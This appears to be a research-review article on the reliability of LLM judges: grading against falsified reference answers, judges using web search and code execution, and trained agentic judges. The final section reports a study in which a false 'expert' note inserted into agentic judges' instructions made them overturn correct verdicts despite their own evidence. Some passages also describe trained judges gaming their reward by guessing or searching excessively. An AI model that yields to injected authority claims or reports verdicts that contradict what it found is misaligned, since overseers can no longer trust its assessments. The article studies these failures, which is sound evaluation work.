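The researchers replaced the reference answers to questions from four existing datasets with false ones. In a random swap, the false answer came from another question in the same dataset and matched the original's type, such as a person for a person or a number for a number. For the question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, Bing Russell replaced Shere Khan. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a more believable false answer. For example, glaciers replaced volcanoes in a question about what Iceland is made of. The researchers kept a plausible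 swap only if all 13 judges considered the false answer wrong.

For each question, they also generated two responses, one that matched the original reference and one that matched the false one. Each judge graded both responses against both references. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, a response is correct if it matches the reference in the prompt, whether or not the reference is true. With Bing Russell as the reference, the judge should therefore accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan". They measured the damage as

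accuracy with the original reference − accuracy with the swapped reference

The table shows this loss in percentage points for six of the judges on two datasets. SciQ contains science questions, and PopQA contains mostly "who" questions.

| Judge | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap | PopQA, random swap | PopQA, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
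| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.6 | 15.7 | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking version | 13.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

In Lee and colleagues' results, GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, while GPT-4o lost up to 48.7. The GPT-5 figures don't support their conclusion that all the judges were substantially affected and that the problem is a fundamental limitation of current LLM judges. The losses were also much smaller for plausible swaps, which are closer to the mistakes a real answer key would contain.

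The losses have different causes in different judges. This table shows how often some of them accepted each response on SciQ when the reference was a random false answer.

| Judge | Accepted the response that matched the false reference | Accepted the true response |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal judge under the researchers' rule | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking version | 92.7% | 76.0% |
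| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |

Llama leaned towards its own knowledge, as Lee and colleagues describe. GPT-4o rejected nearly everything, as if a response had to match both the reference and the model's own knowledge. The small Qwen3 model usually accepted a response that matched either one. The reference did affect the verdicts of GPT-4o and the small Qwen3 model, so it is too simple to say that they ignored it.

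To test whether the judge's own knowledge caused the loss, Lee and colleagues took questions on which a judge's answer differed from the original reference and made the judge's answer the new reference. The loss almost disappeared. They take this as evidence that judges follow the instructions reliably when the reference agrees with the judge's own answer.

But the same result suggests that disagreement alone is not enough to cause the failure. On these questions, the original reference contradicted the judge, yet the judge graded about as accurately with it as with its own answer. Perhaps the judge had low confidence in these answers. Some of the disagreements were about wording, such as "separationism" against "secularism" for the separation of church and state. The result is encouraging for the remedy in *No Free Labels*, where the judge is wrong and the reference is correct.

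The researchers also replaced people in the reference answers with well-known or little-known people, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Every judge lost more accuracy with the well-known ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that judges have more information about famous people and so have stronger reasons to doubt the reference. For example, a judge can easily rule out Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, but an unfamiliar name might be right.

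The losses were small on questions about facts that change quickly and larger on questions about facts that never change. This pattern suits developers, who most need a judge to accept a reference when the facts are newer than the judge's training data.

Larger judges did not consistently follow the reference more closely. With random swaps on SciQ, the loss was larger for Qwen 2.5 72B than for the 7B model (57.6 versus 42.3 points), but smaller for Llama 3.1 70B than for the 8B model (41.1 versus 48.0). A larger model may follow instructions better, but it has also learned more facts that can contradict the reference.

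Training a model to reason seems to matter more. The thinking version of Qwen3 30B lost 13.8 points on the same test, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. On JudgeBench, reasoning helped little when the judge lacked the facts, but here the fact is in the prompt, and the judge only has to stick to its task of comparing the response with the reference.

### Prompts that did not solve the problem

Lee and colleagues tested whether four changes to the prompt would fix this in GPT-4o. The first told the model to base its verdict only on the reference. The second gave it examples of correct grading with swapped references. The third asked it to reason step by step, and the fourth took the majority verdict from several such attempts. The table gives the loss in percentage points.

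| Prompt | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap | PopQA, random swap | PopQA, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Majority of several reasoned verdicts | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The explicit instruction helped in every column, but most of the loss remained. The worked examples made little difference and slightly worsened the results for plausible swaps. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss for plausible swaps but increased it for random swaps on SciQ. The researchers read 50 explanations from random swaps in which the reasoning had changed a correct verdict to an incorrect one. In all 50, the judge explicitly put its own knowledge above the reference. In the Mowgli example, it noted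 that the response repeated an incorrect reference, named Shere Khan as the right answer and marked the response as incorrect.

So asking GPT-4o to reason did not have the same effect as using a model trained to reason. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on examples where the correct verdict requires setting their own beliefs aside. They did not test this, but the strong results of GPT-5 and the thinking version of Qwen3 30B suggest training can change this behaviour.

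### Is overruling a false reference a mistake?

Lee and colleagues defined a correct response as one that matches the reference, so a judge that overrides the reference is wrong by the terms of the task. Some developers need a judge that follows the reference even when it conflicts with what the judge learned in training. For example, a company may have changed its prices since that training ended, or a test may ask what follows from a fictional premise. If the judge applies the reference selectively, the results are hard to interpret because the score depends on both the answer key and the judge's memory.

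But many developers use a reference to check whether the response is true. If the answer key for Abigail's lease mistakenly lists $10,500, a judge that accepts $7,875 has done what the developer wanted. A person told that Mowgli's enemy is Bing Russell would probably suspect a mistake in the answer key and ask about it, but Lee and colleagues' judges had no way to ask.

Whether overruling the reference improves accuracy depends on which source is more reliable. Suppose the judge's own answer is right with probability *b*, the reference is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is the judge is

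*b*(1 − *q*) / [*b*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *b*)*q*]

This is above 50% only when *b* is greater than *q*, so a judge should overrule the reference only if it is more reliable than the reference on that kind of question. GPT-4o answered 75% of the corrected MT-bench questions correctly. Against references that are right 95% of the time, it would be right in only 14% of such conflicts. If only 25 of 40 references are right, as in the original MT-bench set, it would be right in 64%. The 64% is probably too high, because some of the faulty references had the right final answer, and because GPT-4 wrote the references and GPT-4o may share some of its errors.

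GPT-4o's behaviour on the random swaps is a mistake by either standard. A judge should accept "Bing Russell" if it follows the reference and "Shere Khan" if it follows the truth, but on SciQ, GPT-4o accepted each kind of response only about 14% of the time.

Some conflicts come from the question rather than the answer key. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was grading answers against a single reference, and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference assumed the user wanted to know who played the girl in the 2003 film. The response said it was reading the question as being about the characters in the story, and described them as unnamed. The judge ignored the reference and accepted the response. The paper finds the response hard to fault and treats the case as a limitation of grading against one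 interpretation. But the book calls the girl Sally, so the response was at least partly wrong even on its own reading.

A developer can avoid forcing this choice by asking the judge both whether the response matches the reference and whether the reference looks wrong. The first answer keeps the scores consistent, and the second gives a person a short list of references to check. This would have been useful for MT-bench, whose faulty references were in public use until people reviewed them by hand. But the judge's doubts about a reference are only as reliable as its knowledge. If the Leeds timetable changed last week, both the reference and the judge's knowledge may be out of date, and only a judge that can look up the new timetable will notice.

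## Evaluation Agent: a judge with web search and code execution

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes the Evaluation Agent, a judge that searches the web to check factual claims and runs code to check programs and arithmetic. The researchers, from the University of Cambridge and Apple, compared its verdicts with those of ordinary judges on the same pairs, which the Skywork paper did not do. All the judges were OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with newer ones.

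### From a pair of responses to a verdict

The agent has three tools: a fact checker, a code runner and a maths checker. It handles each pair in three steps:

1. **Choose the tools.** A language model answers fixed questions about each response. For the fact checker, it notes whether the response contains checkable facts, whether it reads like an encyclopedia page, and how likely a web search is to help, on a scale from zero to five. The other two tools have one question each.
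2. **Run them.** Each chosen tool runs once per response. The code runner, for example, can write tests for a program, execute them and report a conclusion.
3. **Decide.** A language model reads the prompt, the responses and the tools' reports, then picks a response. It cannot call a tie.

If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge decides. If tools seem useful for only one of the two responses, the agent randomly either continues with the tools or hands the pair to the ordinary judge.

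This leaves the model little to plan. Findeis and colleagues gave it more freedom in early versions, but those were too unreliable. Some later judges, such as the one in *SAGE* (2026), revise their searches based on what they have already found.

### One sentence through the fact checker

The fact checker adapts the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024 for grading long answers. The original used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google search, according to *HalluLens* (2025).

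In one pair from the study, both responses describe the Leaning Tower of Pisa. One has a sentence saying that the final design included nine storeys and had columns and arches that echo the cathedral next door. The other response gives eight storeys, which is correct. The checker would process the sentence about nine storeys roughly as follows:

1. **Split it into single claims.** One claim is "The final design included nine storeys." Another is about the columns and arches.
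2. **Make each claim self-contained.** The first becomes "The final design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa included nine storeys." Without the tower's name, a search would be useless.
3. **Search.** The model runs up to three web searches for the claim.
4. **Judge the support.** The model compares the claim with the search results. If they give eight storeys, it marks the claim as false.

The model that makes the final decision receives a list of claims, each with a green tick or a red cross, but not the search results, so it can't identify crosses that came from unreliable websites. The checker must also mark every claim as true or false, so an obscure but true claim may get a cross if the search finds nothing about it.

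SAFE discards claims irrelevant to the question, but the Evaluation Agent keeps them and leaves the selection to the final model. The choice of search engine may not matter much for encyclopedic topics. When *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search, its counts of supported and unsupported claims per answer correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82, respectively.

Small errors add up when a response contains many claims. Suppose two responses make 20 claims each, and only one of the 40 claims is false. The checker puts a cross on a false claim 90% of the time and on a true one 5% of the time, and its errors are independent. A judge that picks the response with fewer crosses, and guesses when they are equal, would be right only about 73% of the time. If the checker looked only at the one claim on which the responses differ, the judge would be right more often:

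0.9 × 0.95 + ½(0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 92.5%

### Results on long factual answers

To test the fact checker, Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 questions. They then changed one to three facts in one of the answers, such as a name, number or date, and tried to keep the style the same. A judge therefore had to choose between the answers mainly on their facts.

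The ordinary judges got either a simple prompt, which just asks for the better response, or a detailed one from the Arena-Hard benchmark, which also tells the judge to write its own answer first. The table shows agreement with the gold labels on this test and two others.

| Test | Ordinary judge | Without tools | With the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, 100 pairs | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
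| | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition code, 310 pairs | GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH, 483 pairs | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 88% | 93% |

The 81% and 80% on factual answers come from almost the same verdicts, because the agent left only 2.2% of these pairs to the ordinary judge and the researchers reused the agent's verdicts on the rest. The size of the gain therefore depends almost entirely on how well the ordinary judge did on its own.

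Changing the prompt alone raised GPT-4o from 63% to 78%, which is most of the agent's gain over the simple prompt. The agent's further gain, from 78% to 80%, could easily be chance with 100 pairs. A developer who compared the agent only with the simple prompt would credit the tools with an improvement that a better prompt could mostly provide.

Three people without special expertise judged the same pairs and agreed with the gold labels 76.8% of the time, excluding the 18% of their verdicts that were ties. Counting each tie as half correct would lower their agreement to about 72%. The agent did better than them, even though it always had to pick a winner.

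### Search or closer attention?

Unlike an ordinary judge, the agent can search the web. It also breaks each response into claims and considers them one at a time, which could help a judge use knowledge it already has. Findeis and colleagues did not test the fact checker without search, but another team ran a similar comparison.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks only the factual differences between two responses. A language model lists the differences, writes questions about them, gathers evidence once, either from Google or from its own knowledge, and gives each response a factuality score. The system adds this score to an ordinary reward model's score.

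With GPT-4o mini, the system scored 68.2% on JudgeBench's knowledge questions when it used the model's own knowledge and 60.7% when it used Google. Without the fact checker, it scored 52.9%. Search also lowered its scores slightly on RM-Bench, another test of reward models. With Llama 3 8B, search raised the JudgeBench score from 52.9% to 55.2% but lowered both RM-Bench scores by more than three points. Peng and colleagues suspect that the search results contained irrelevant or misleading material.

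Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter without the agent's fixed steps. Its agreement stayed about the same or fell on all four datasets they tried. With the detailed prompt, it often didn't follow the required output format, so many of its answers contained no readable verdict.

So checking specific claims helped even without search, but adding search didn't help unless the model had a procedure for using it. For models of that generation, much of the benefit may have come from prompting them to check the claims that mattered. This is plausible for claims about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, which a model has probably read about many times, but it wouldn't work for the time of the last train from Leeds to York, which the model would have to look up.

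### Choosing between two programs

For the coding test, Findeis and colleagues took 310 competition problems from the APPS dataset. They paired each problem's correct program from the dataset with an incorrect one written by GPT-4. Ordinary judges chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time.

A judge that couldn't tell the programs apart would be right about half the time, so these judges must have favoured something about the incorrect ones. Findeis and colleagues suggest the cause may be self-preference, since the judges and GPT-4 all come from OpenAI. The test cannot confirm this because GPT-4 wrote every incorrect program and none of the correct ones.

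The judges may instead have been reacting to style. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that longer variable names and comments vouching for the code made judges assess a program more favourably, even though neither affects whether it works. GPT-4's programs may have had more of these features than the reference solutions.

In *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the same model wrote both programs in each pair, so a preference for one author could not affect the verdict. Judges that do not reason at length, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right on 53% to 59% of the code-generation pairs, which is poor but above chance. This suggests that authorship or style biased the judges towards GPT-4's programs on APPS. The comparison is indirect because the two studies used different problems and mostly different judges. A better test would add pairs in which GPT-4 wrote the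 correct program and a person wrote the incorrect one. A judge that favours GPT-4's code should do unusually well on those pairs.

Running the code raised agreement to 71% and 72%. The agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo did almost as well as the one based on GPT-4o, so the test results seem to have mattered more than the choice of model. This is the study's clearest case of a tool counteracting a bias. Some bias may remain, however, because in every remaining error the agent chose GPT-4's program.

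Some of those errors may come from the labels. In the example the paper prints, the GPT-4 program labeled incorrect appears to use the same method as the reference solution, and it gives the right output on both sample inputs. If it is correct, the pair has no winner, though one example can't show how common such pairs are.

*CodeJudge-Eval* (2024) also found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were poor at judging APPS programs without running them, even when they could solve some of the problems themselves. Newer models do better. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length, chose the correct program in 82% of the code-generation pairs without running anything. It scored 62% on the hardest pairs, but a low score is likely there because the group consists of pairs that strong judges often got wrong.

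A code runner would therefore probably add less to a current judge than it added to GPT-4o, except on difficult programs. Reasoning did not remove position bias, either. For some models, accuracy changed by up to 14 points depending on whether the correct program came first or second. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a judge to run code while it reasons.

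### When the arithmetic is already right

The agent did worst on 116 school maths problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve. Each pair contained the reference solution and GPT-4o's wrong answer. The agent's agreement was around 56%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with so few pairs. GPT-4o with the detailed prompt and no tools did better than every version of the agent.

These pairs were hard for GPT-4o to judge because judges do much worse on questions they cannot answer, as Krumdick and colleagues found. A calculator helps only with mistakes in calculation. In one problem, Carlos plants a lemon tree for $90. Each year it produces seven lemons, which he sells for $1.50 each, and costs $3 to look after. The task is to work out how many years it will take before he starts earning money.

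Both responses work out that he makes $7.50 a year and recovers the $90 after 12 years. GPT-4o answers 12, while the reference solution gives 13 because that is the first year in which his total earnings exceed the $90. A program would confirm every calculation in both, so the verdict depends on how the judge reads "before he starts earning money".

Findeis and colleagues checked the 116 problems against publicly reported errors in the dataset and found two with incorrect reference solutions. They solved the other problems by hand and found no other errors. On the two faulty problems, the agent consistently preferred GPT-4o's correct answer and was marked wrong. The two errors changed the results by less than two points.

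The agent did much better on RewardMATH, where it reached 93% with either prompt. The incorrect solutions there were not limited to GPT-4o's own failures, so more of them may have had errors that a calculation could reveal. These scores come from a single run, but the gains of 5 and 17 points are large for 483 pairs.

### Themis, an earlier reward model with tools

A judge needs less skill to use a tool when the tool's output is the answer. In *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Li, Chai and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model called Themis to use seven tools, including a calculator, a translator, a weather service and Google search. Themis decides whether it needs a tool, calls one if so, reads the result, writes a rationale and then scores the response.

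The reward model with tools averaged 93.3% accuracy across eight kinds of question, compared with 75.6% for a similar model without tools. It was right on all the calendar and weather questions, and it scored 90.9% on translation, where the other model scored 33.7%. But on questions that needed Google, it scored 64.9%, below the other model's 72.4%.

The Google result depended on whether the models were trained on Google questions alone or jointly with other tasks. When Li and colleagues trained each model only on Google questions, Themis scored 76.1% and the ordinary model 65.1%. They attribute the decline in joint training to messy data from varied sources, especially Reddit. Search results also take more interpretation than a weather report, which may have made using search harder to learn alongside the other skills.

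Themis appears to rely heavily on what its tools return. When the researchers altered the results, for instance by changing New York's weather from sunny to raining, Themis nearly always changed its preference to match. A developer wants a judge to follow a reliable weather service, but following an unreliable website would be a weakness.

When Findeis and colleagues tried Themis on their own data, the large gains it had shown on its own test questions did not carry over. It agreed with the gold labels only 48.0% to 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Its code tool needs ready-made tests for each program, which ordinary preference pairs don't include. Findeis and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have set Themis up incorrectly.

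### What the tools cost

A fact check takes far more work than an ordinary verdict, which needs one model call. If two responses contain 20 claims each, the Evaluation Agent makes 40 calls to rewrite the claims and another 40 to judge them, with up to 120 web searches in between. Checking only the differences, as Peng and colleagues do, avoids much of this work when the responses overlap.

Tools can also make verdicts worse. On 1,554 chat and safety pairs from RewardBench, for which the tools were not designed, the agent's agreement was at most about two points below the ordinary judge's. The agent passed 73.9% of these pairs to the ordinary judge, so any loss came from the other 26.1%, where it used its tools. A two-point loss overall means a loss of nearly eight points on those pairs.

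Findeis and colleagues read 30 of the pairs that the agent misjudged after using tools. In nine, it had used the wrong tool. Some of these nine involved dangerous requests, where the gold label favoured a refusal but the agent checked the facts and chose the more accurate response. The ordinary judge also got 18 of the 30 wrong, including six of the nine with the wrong tool, so better tool selection alone would have fixed few of these errors. The researchers suggest adding a tool that recognises dangerous requests, since nearly half of the 1,554 pairs concern safety.

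Agreement fell most on simple programming tasks, by up to nine points. Ordinary judges based on GPT-4-style models were already right on more than 97% of these pairs, so running code could fix few errors but could introduce many new ones. On short factual questions and simple maths, the agent matched or slightly improved on the stronger judges.

A developer should therefore first measure how well the ordinary judge does with a good prompt, and add a tool only for the kinds of question where the tool is more reliable. A tool is easier to justify for competition code, where the ordinary judges did worse than a coin toss, than for simple programs.

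### Questions that search cannot settle

Findeis and colleagues mainly used pairs on which experts agree and avoided contentious topics. Their results therefore cover missing knowledge and checkable errors, but not how the agent handles ill-posed comparisons.

The Evaluation Agent's design offers little help when several answers are valid. For the kitten names, it would probably choose no tools and pass the pair to the ordinary judge, which would choose between Pebble and Smoke as before. If it did use a tool, it would still have to pick a winner.

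The fact checker could make a less obvious mistake on the tipping question by assuming a country. To make "You should leave 20%" self-contained, it needs to name one, but the user hasn't said which country they mean. If the model adds "in the United States", the search will support the claim. If it adds "in Japan" to the advice against tipping, the search will support that too. The agent would then mark both responses as correct, even though the user's country is still unknown.

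The agent is better suited to the question about the last train from Leeds, but it runs only a few searches, and these may return an old timetable or just the rail company's home page.

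## Agentic judges: gathering evidence over many steps

If a search for the last train from Leeds brings up an old timetable, a person looks for a newer one. An agentic judge can do the same, because it chooses each step after reading the result of the previous one. It might compare the two responses, 23:12 and 23:40, like this:

1. **Plan.** The responses differ only in the departure time, so the judge decides to check that.
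2. **Search.** It looks for a timetable and finds one that gives 23:40.
3. **Read.** The page carries last year's date, so the judge doesn't rely on it.
4. **Revise the plan.** It looks for the current timetable on the rail company's website.
5. **Decide.** The current timetable gives 23:12. The judge picks that response and cites the page.

A judge that ran one fixed search would have stopped at the old timetable and picked the wrong response.

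### The judging loop

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this process as a loop. At step *t*, the state *s*ₜ contains the prompt, the responses and everything the judge has found so far. The judge's policy π chooses an action *a*ₜ, such as a search, and the action returns an observation *o*ₜ, such as a web page. The judge then adds the observation to its state:

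*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *s*ₜ),  *o*ₜ = Ω(*a*ₜ),  *s*ₜ₊₁ = *u*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

When the loop ends, the judge bases its verdict on the final state, whereas an ordinary judge has no loop and bases it on the first state.

Judges differ in how much control they have over gathering evidence. Some follow a sequence of checks that a developer wrote in advance. Others look at the case, write a plan and carry it out. The Evaluation Agent chooses its tools after seeing the pair but doesn't reconsider the choice. The most flexible judges change their plan as results arrive. You et al. count all of these as agentic, as long as the findings affect the verdict. Taking a vote among several independent verdicts does not qualify.

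Each extra step takes time and money and can go wrong. Suppose a judge must pick the right claim to check, find a good page, read it correctly and apply it to the responses. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed only 81% of the time. You et al. warn that a verdict can look well supported even when one of the steps behind it failed.

### Five agentic judges on three benchmarks

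You et al. compared five agentic judges with three judges that reason at length but have no tools. They used published scores where they existed and ran the missing tests themselves.

| Judge | Extra checks | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Runs code | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Modeling | Checks facts and instructions | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Several models each check one aspect | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
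| VerifiAgent | Picks a tool for each type of reasoning | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Seven tools | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | None | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM | None | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | None | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

The agentic judge TIR-Judge scored highest on RewardBench and RM-Bench, but the other four agentic judges all scored below the three tool-free judges on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. You et al. conclude that agentic judges are not uniformly better, and that the best tool-free judges match or slightly beat the best agentic one on JudgeBench.

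The JudgeBench conclusion depends on a doubtful score for TIR-Judge. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced TIR-Judge, reports 72.0 on JudgeBench for the version whose other two scores match the survey's. A score of 72.0 would put TIR-Judge ahead of all three tool-free judges in the table, though the same paper lists a larger tool-free version of RM-R1 at 78.4.

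The table can't show how much the tools contributed, because the judges also differ in their underlying models and training. A rough comparison is possible for the system by Peng and colleagues, which adds its checks to a reward model called ArmoRM. The TIR-Judge paper lists ArmoRM alone at 90.3 on RewardBench and 67.7 on RM-Bench. The complete system scored nearly three points lower on both, so its checks may have done more harm than good on these pairs.

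Benchmarks like these can understate the value of evidence, because a judge can settle many of the pairs by careful reading. TIR-Judge scored 60.8 on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, below all three tool-free judges, because running code rarely reveals an unfamiliar fact. Some tool-free judges may also do better because they are familiar with the test. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenReward* that RM-R1's training data overlaps substantially with RewardBench.

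The benchmarks can also overstate the value of evidence, because every pair has a labelled winner and in many pairs the loser contains a checkable error. Everyday preference data also includes pairs in which neither response is better, such as the two kitten names.

### Training a judge to search

Most agentic judges use models that were not trained to gather evidence for a verdict. Hu and colleagues trained OpenReward, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, to do this by searching Wikipedia, scientific papers on arXiv and medical papers on PubMed. They call it a reward model, but it works as a pairwise judge. It writes some reasoning, runs a search and reads the results, then repeats these steps until it answers A or B.

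The training uses reinforcement learning. For each pair, the model makes five attempts, and each attempt earns a reward:

- A wrong verdict earns 0.
- A correct verdict earns 1.
- A correct verdict with a suitable choice of tool earns 1.5.

Training then compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group. If the five attempts earn 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.8, so training makes the first three more likely and the last two less likely.

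The bonus for tools depends on a correct verdict because two alternatives worked badly. When Hu and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, the model largely stopped searching and guessed. Rewarding suitable searches even after a wrong verdict made it search far too much, because searching was an easy way to earn points.

Training and testing required many answer pairs with known winners, so a language model wrote a question about a document and then answered it twice, once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document counts as the better one. This produced about 27,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs without human labels. The table gives average accuracy across the Wikipedia, scientific and medical test questions.

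| Judge | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58.3% | 63.2% |
| 7-billion-parameter judges trained on these pairs | 68.0% | 91.3% |

The first four judges followed a fixed procedure of retrieving documents and then judging, and they gained between two and nine points. The trained judge with search beat RM-R1, a trained judge without search, by 23 points. Both started from Qwen 2.5 7B, but RM-R1 had already been trained on other data, so the two differ in more than search.

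The test also suits a judge that can search unusually well. Only the preferred answer draws on the source document, and the judge can search collections of the same kind, so it may succeed by finding the source and choosing the answer that resembles it. That is useful when the source is right and complete, but it is easier than comparing two answers that rely on different sources.

A judge might be able to learn to reject some answers from their wording alone, without searching. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the rejected answer begins with a statement that the provided information doesn't cover the topic and that the model will rely on its own knowledge. Such wording can't explain the whole result, since the tool-free judge was trained on the same pairs and reached only 68%.

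Without search, DeepSeek agreed with only 33% of the labels on the medical questions and Gemini with 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Either these judges strongly favored answers written without the source, or many of those answers were better and the labels were wrong.

On benchmarks that other researchers built, the advantage was much smaller. OpenReward averaged 78.5% on RewardBench and PandaLM, a test with human preference labels, while the tool-free RRM averaged 78.1%. OpenReward was trained on 27,000 examples, far fewer than RRM's 420,000. OpenReward also beat RM-R1 by nine points on RewardBench, but Hu and colleagues list RM-R1 at 68.3%, whereas the TIR-Judge paper lists a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 at 85.2%. The real difference could therefore be small or even reversed.

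Better verdicts also led to slightly better chat models. Hu and colleagues had each judge choose training pairs for Qwen 2.5 7B. The model's average score on three question-answering tests rose from 45.9% to 47.1% with pairs chosen by RM-R1 and to 48.0% with pairs chosen by OpenReward. They don't report what the judge costs to run, so the cost of the extra 0.9 points is unknown.

### Training a judge to run code

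TIR-Judge learned to write and run short programs instead of searching. In one example, a user wants a letter written entirely in capitals, with at least 40 Os. TIR-Judge wrote a program that counted 58 Os in the first response and 60 in the second, but also found that the second wasn't all capitals, so it correctly chose the first. Qwen3 8B, the model TIR-Judge started from, tried to count without a program. It got 23 and 20, then chose the second response because it supposedly had more.

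The judge receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict in the required format with at most three code runs, all free of errors. It gets 0.1 for a correct verdict that breaks any of these rules, and 0 for a wrong verdict. For safety and general helpfulness prompts, the format rule also forbids tools. The researchers therefore decided in advance that these prompts don't need code, although they wanted the judge to learn when code was unnecessary.

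Access to code helped little without training. Qwen3 8B's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 65.7% on the correctness questions in PPE, and fell from 61.3% to 52.5% on IFBench, a test of instruction following. After training with code, its accuracy was 75.7% on the PPE questions and 68.9% on IFBench.

A fairer comparison uses the same data and training with code switched off. The judge with code did better on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety. This fits the idea that tools help most when they can measure some property of the response. It is weaker evidence about whether tools could ever help with chat, because the reward discouraged TIR-Judge from using them there.

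The TIR-Judge paper reports that its judge takes no longer per verdict than other reasoning judges, because the researchers kept short successful attempts with few tool calls as training examples. This may not hold for web search, which can add long pages for the judge to read.

The paper also reports that TIR-Judge reaches 96% of Claude Opus 4's performance on RewardBench 2. But this figure compares TIR-Judge's average of 73.4 on five groups of questions with a Claude average of 76.5 that includes a sixth group, Ties. On the same five groups, Claude averages 75.0, so TIR-Judge reaches about 98% of its score. The five-group comparison leaves out Ties, the questions with several correct answers, where a small program would have little to measure.

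### A false note can outweigh the evidence

Better access to evidence helps only if the judge acts on what it finds. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grounded but Not Immune* by giving agentic judges a false hint about the verdict. The judges decided whether another AI agent had completed a task, rather than comparing two responses, and they could inspect the agent's work with tools.

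The researchers used about 980 completed tasks from five datasets, covering databases, file management, web research, work in a computer terminal and software repairs. Automatic checks or existing labels supplied the correct verdicts. Each judge first assessed each task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with a note in the judge's instructions claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

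In one task, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, queried the database, found all 200 records and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. When it was given a note saying that an expert had verified that the agent failed, it ran similar queries and again found all 200 records. But it changed its verdict to a fail, with a confidence of 0.70, and explained: "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

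On average across the 20 combinations of judge and dataset, the false note overturned 31% of initially correct verdicts, or about a quarter if every task counts equally. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 3% for Sonnet on software repairs to 77% for Qwen3 235B on databases, though the 77% comes from only 47 tasks. Some verdicts would have changed without a note, but random variation is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

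| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Note contradicts only correct verdicts | Note contradicts every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without a note, but the least accurate when the note contradicted its correct verdicts. A developer who chose a judge by its accuracy without a note would therefore have picked the one most easily misled. The last column is higher because the note sometimes corrected a mistake. For Sonnet, the corrections and new errors almost cancelled out.

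Brown and colleagues had three language models compare the records of each judge's work with and without the note. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, but then deferred to the note. In other cases, a judge invented a requirement or stopped looking too soon, which the two open-weight judges did more often.

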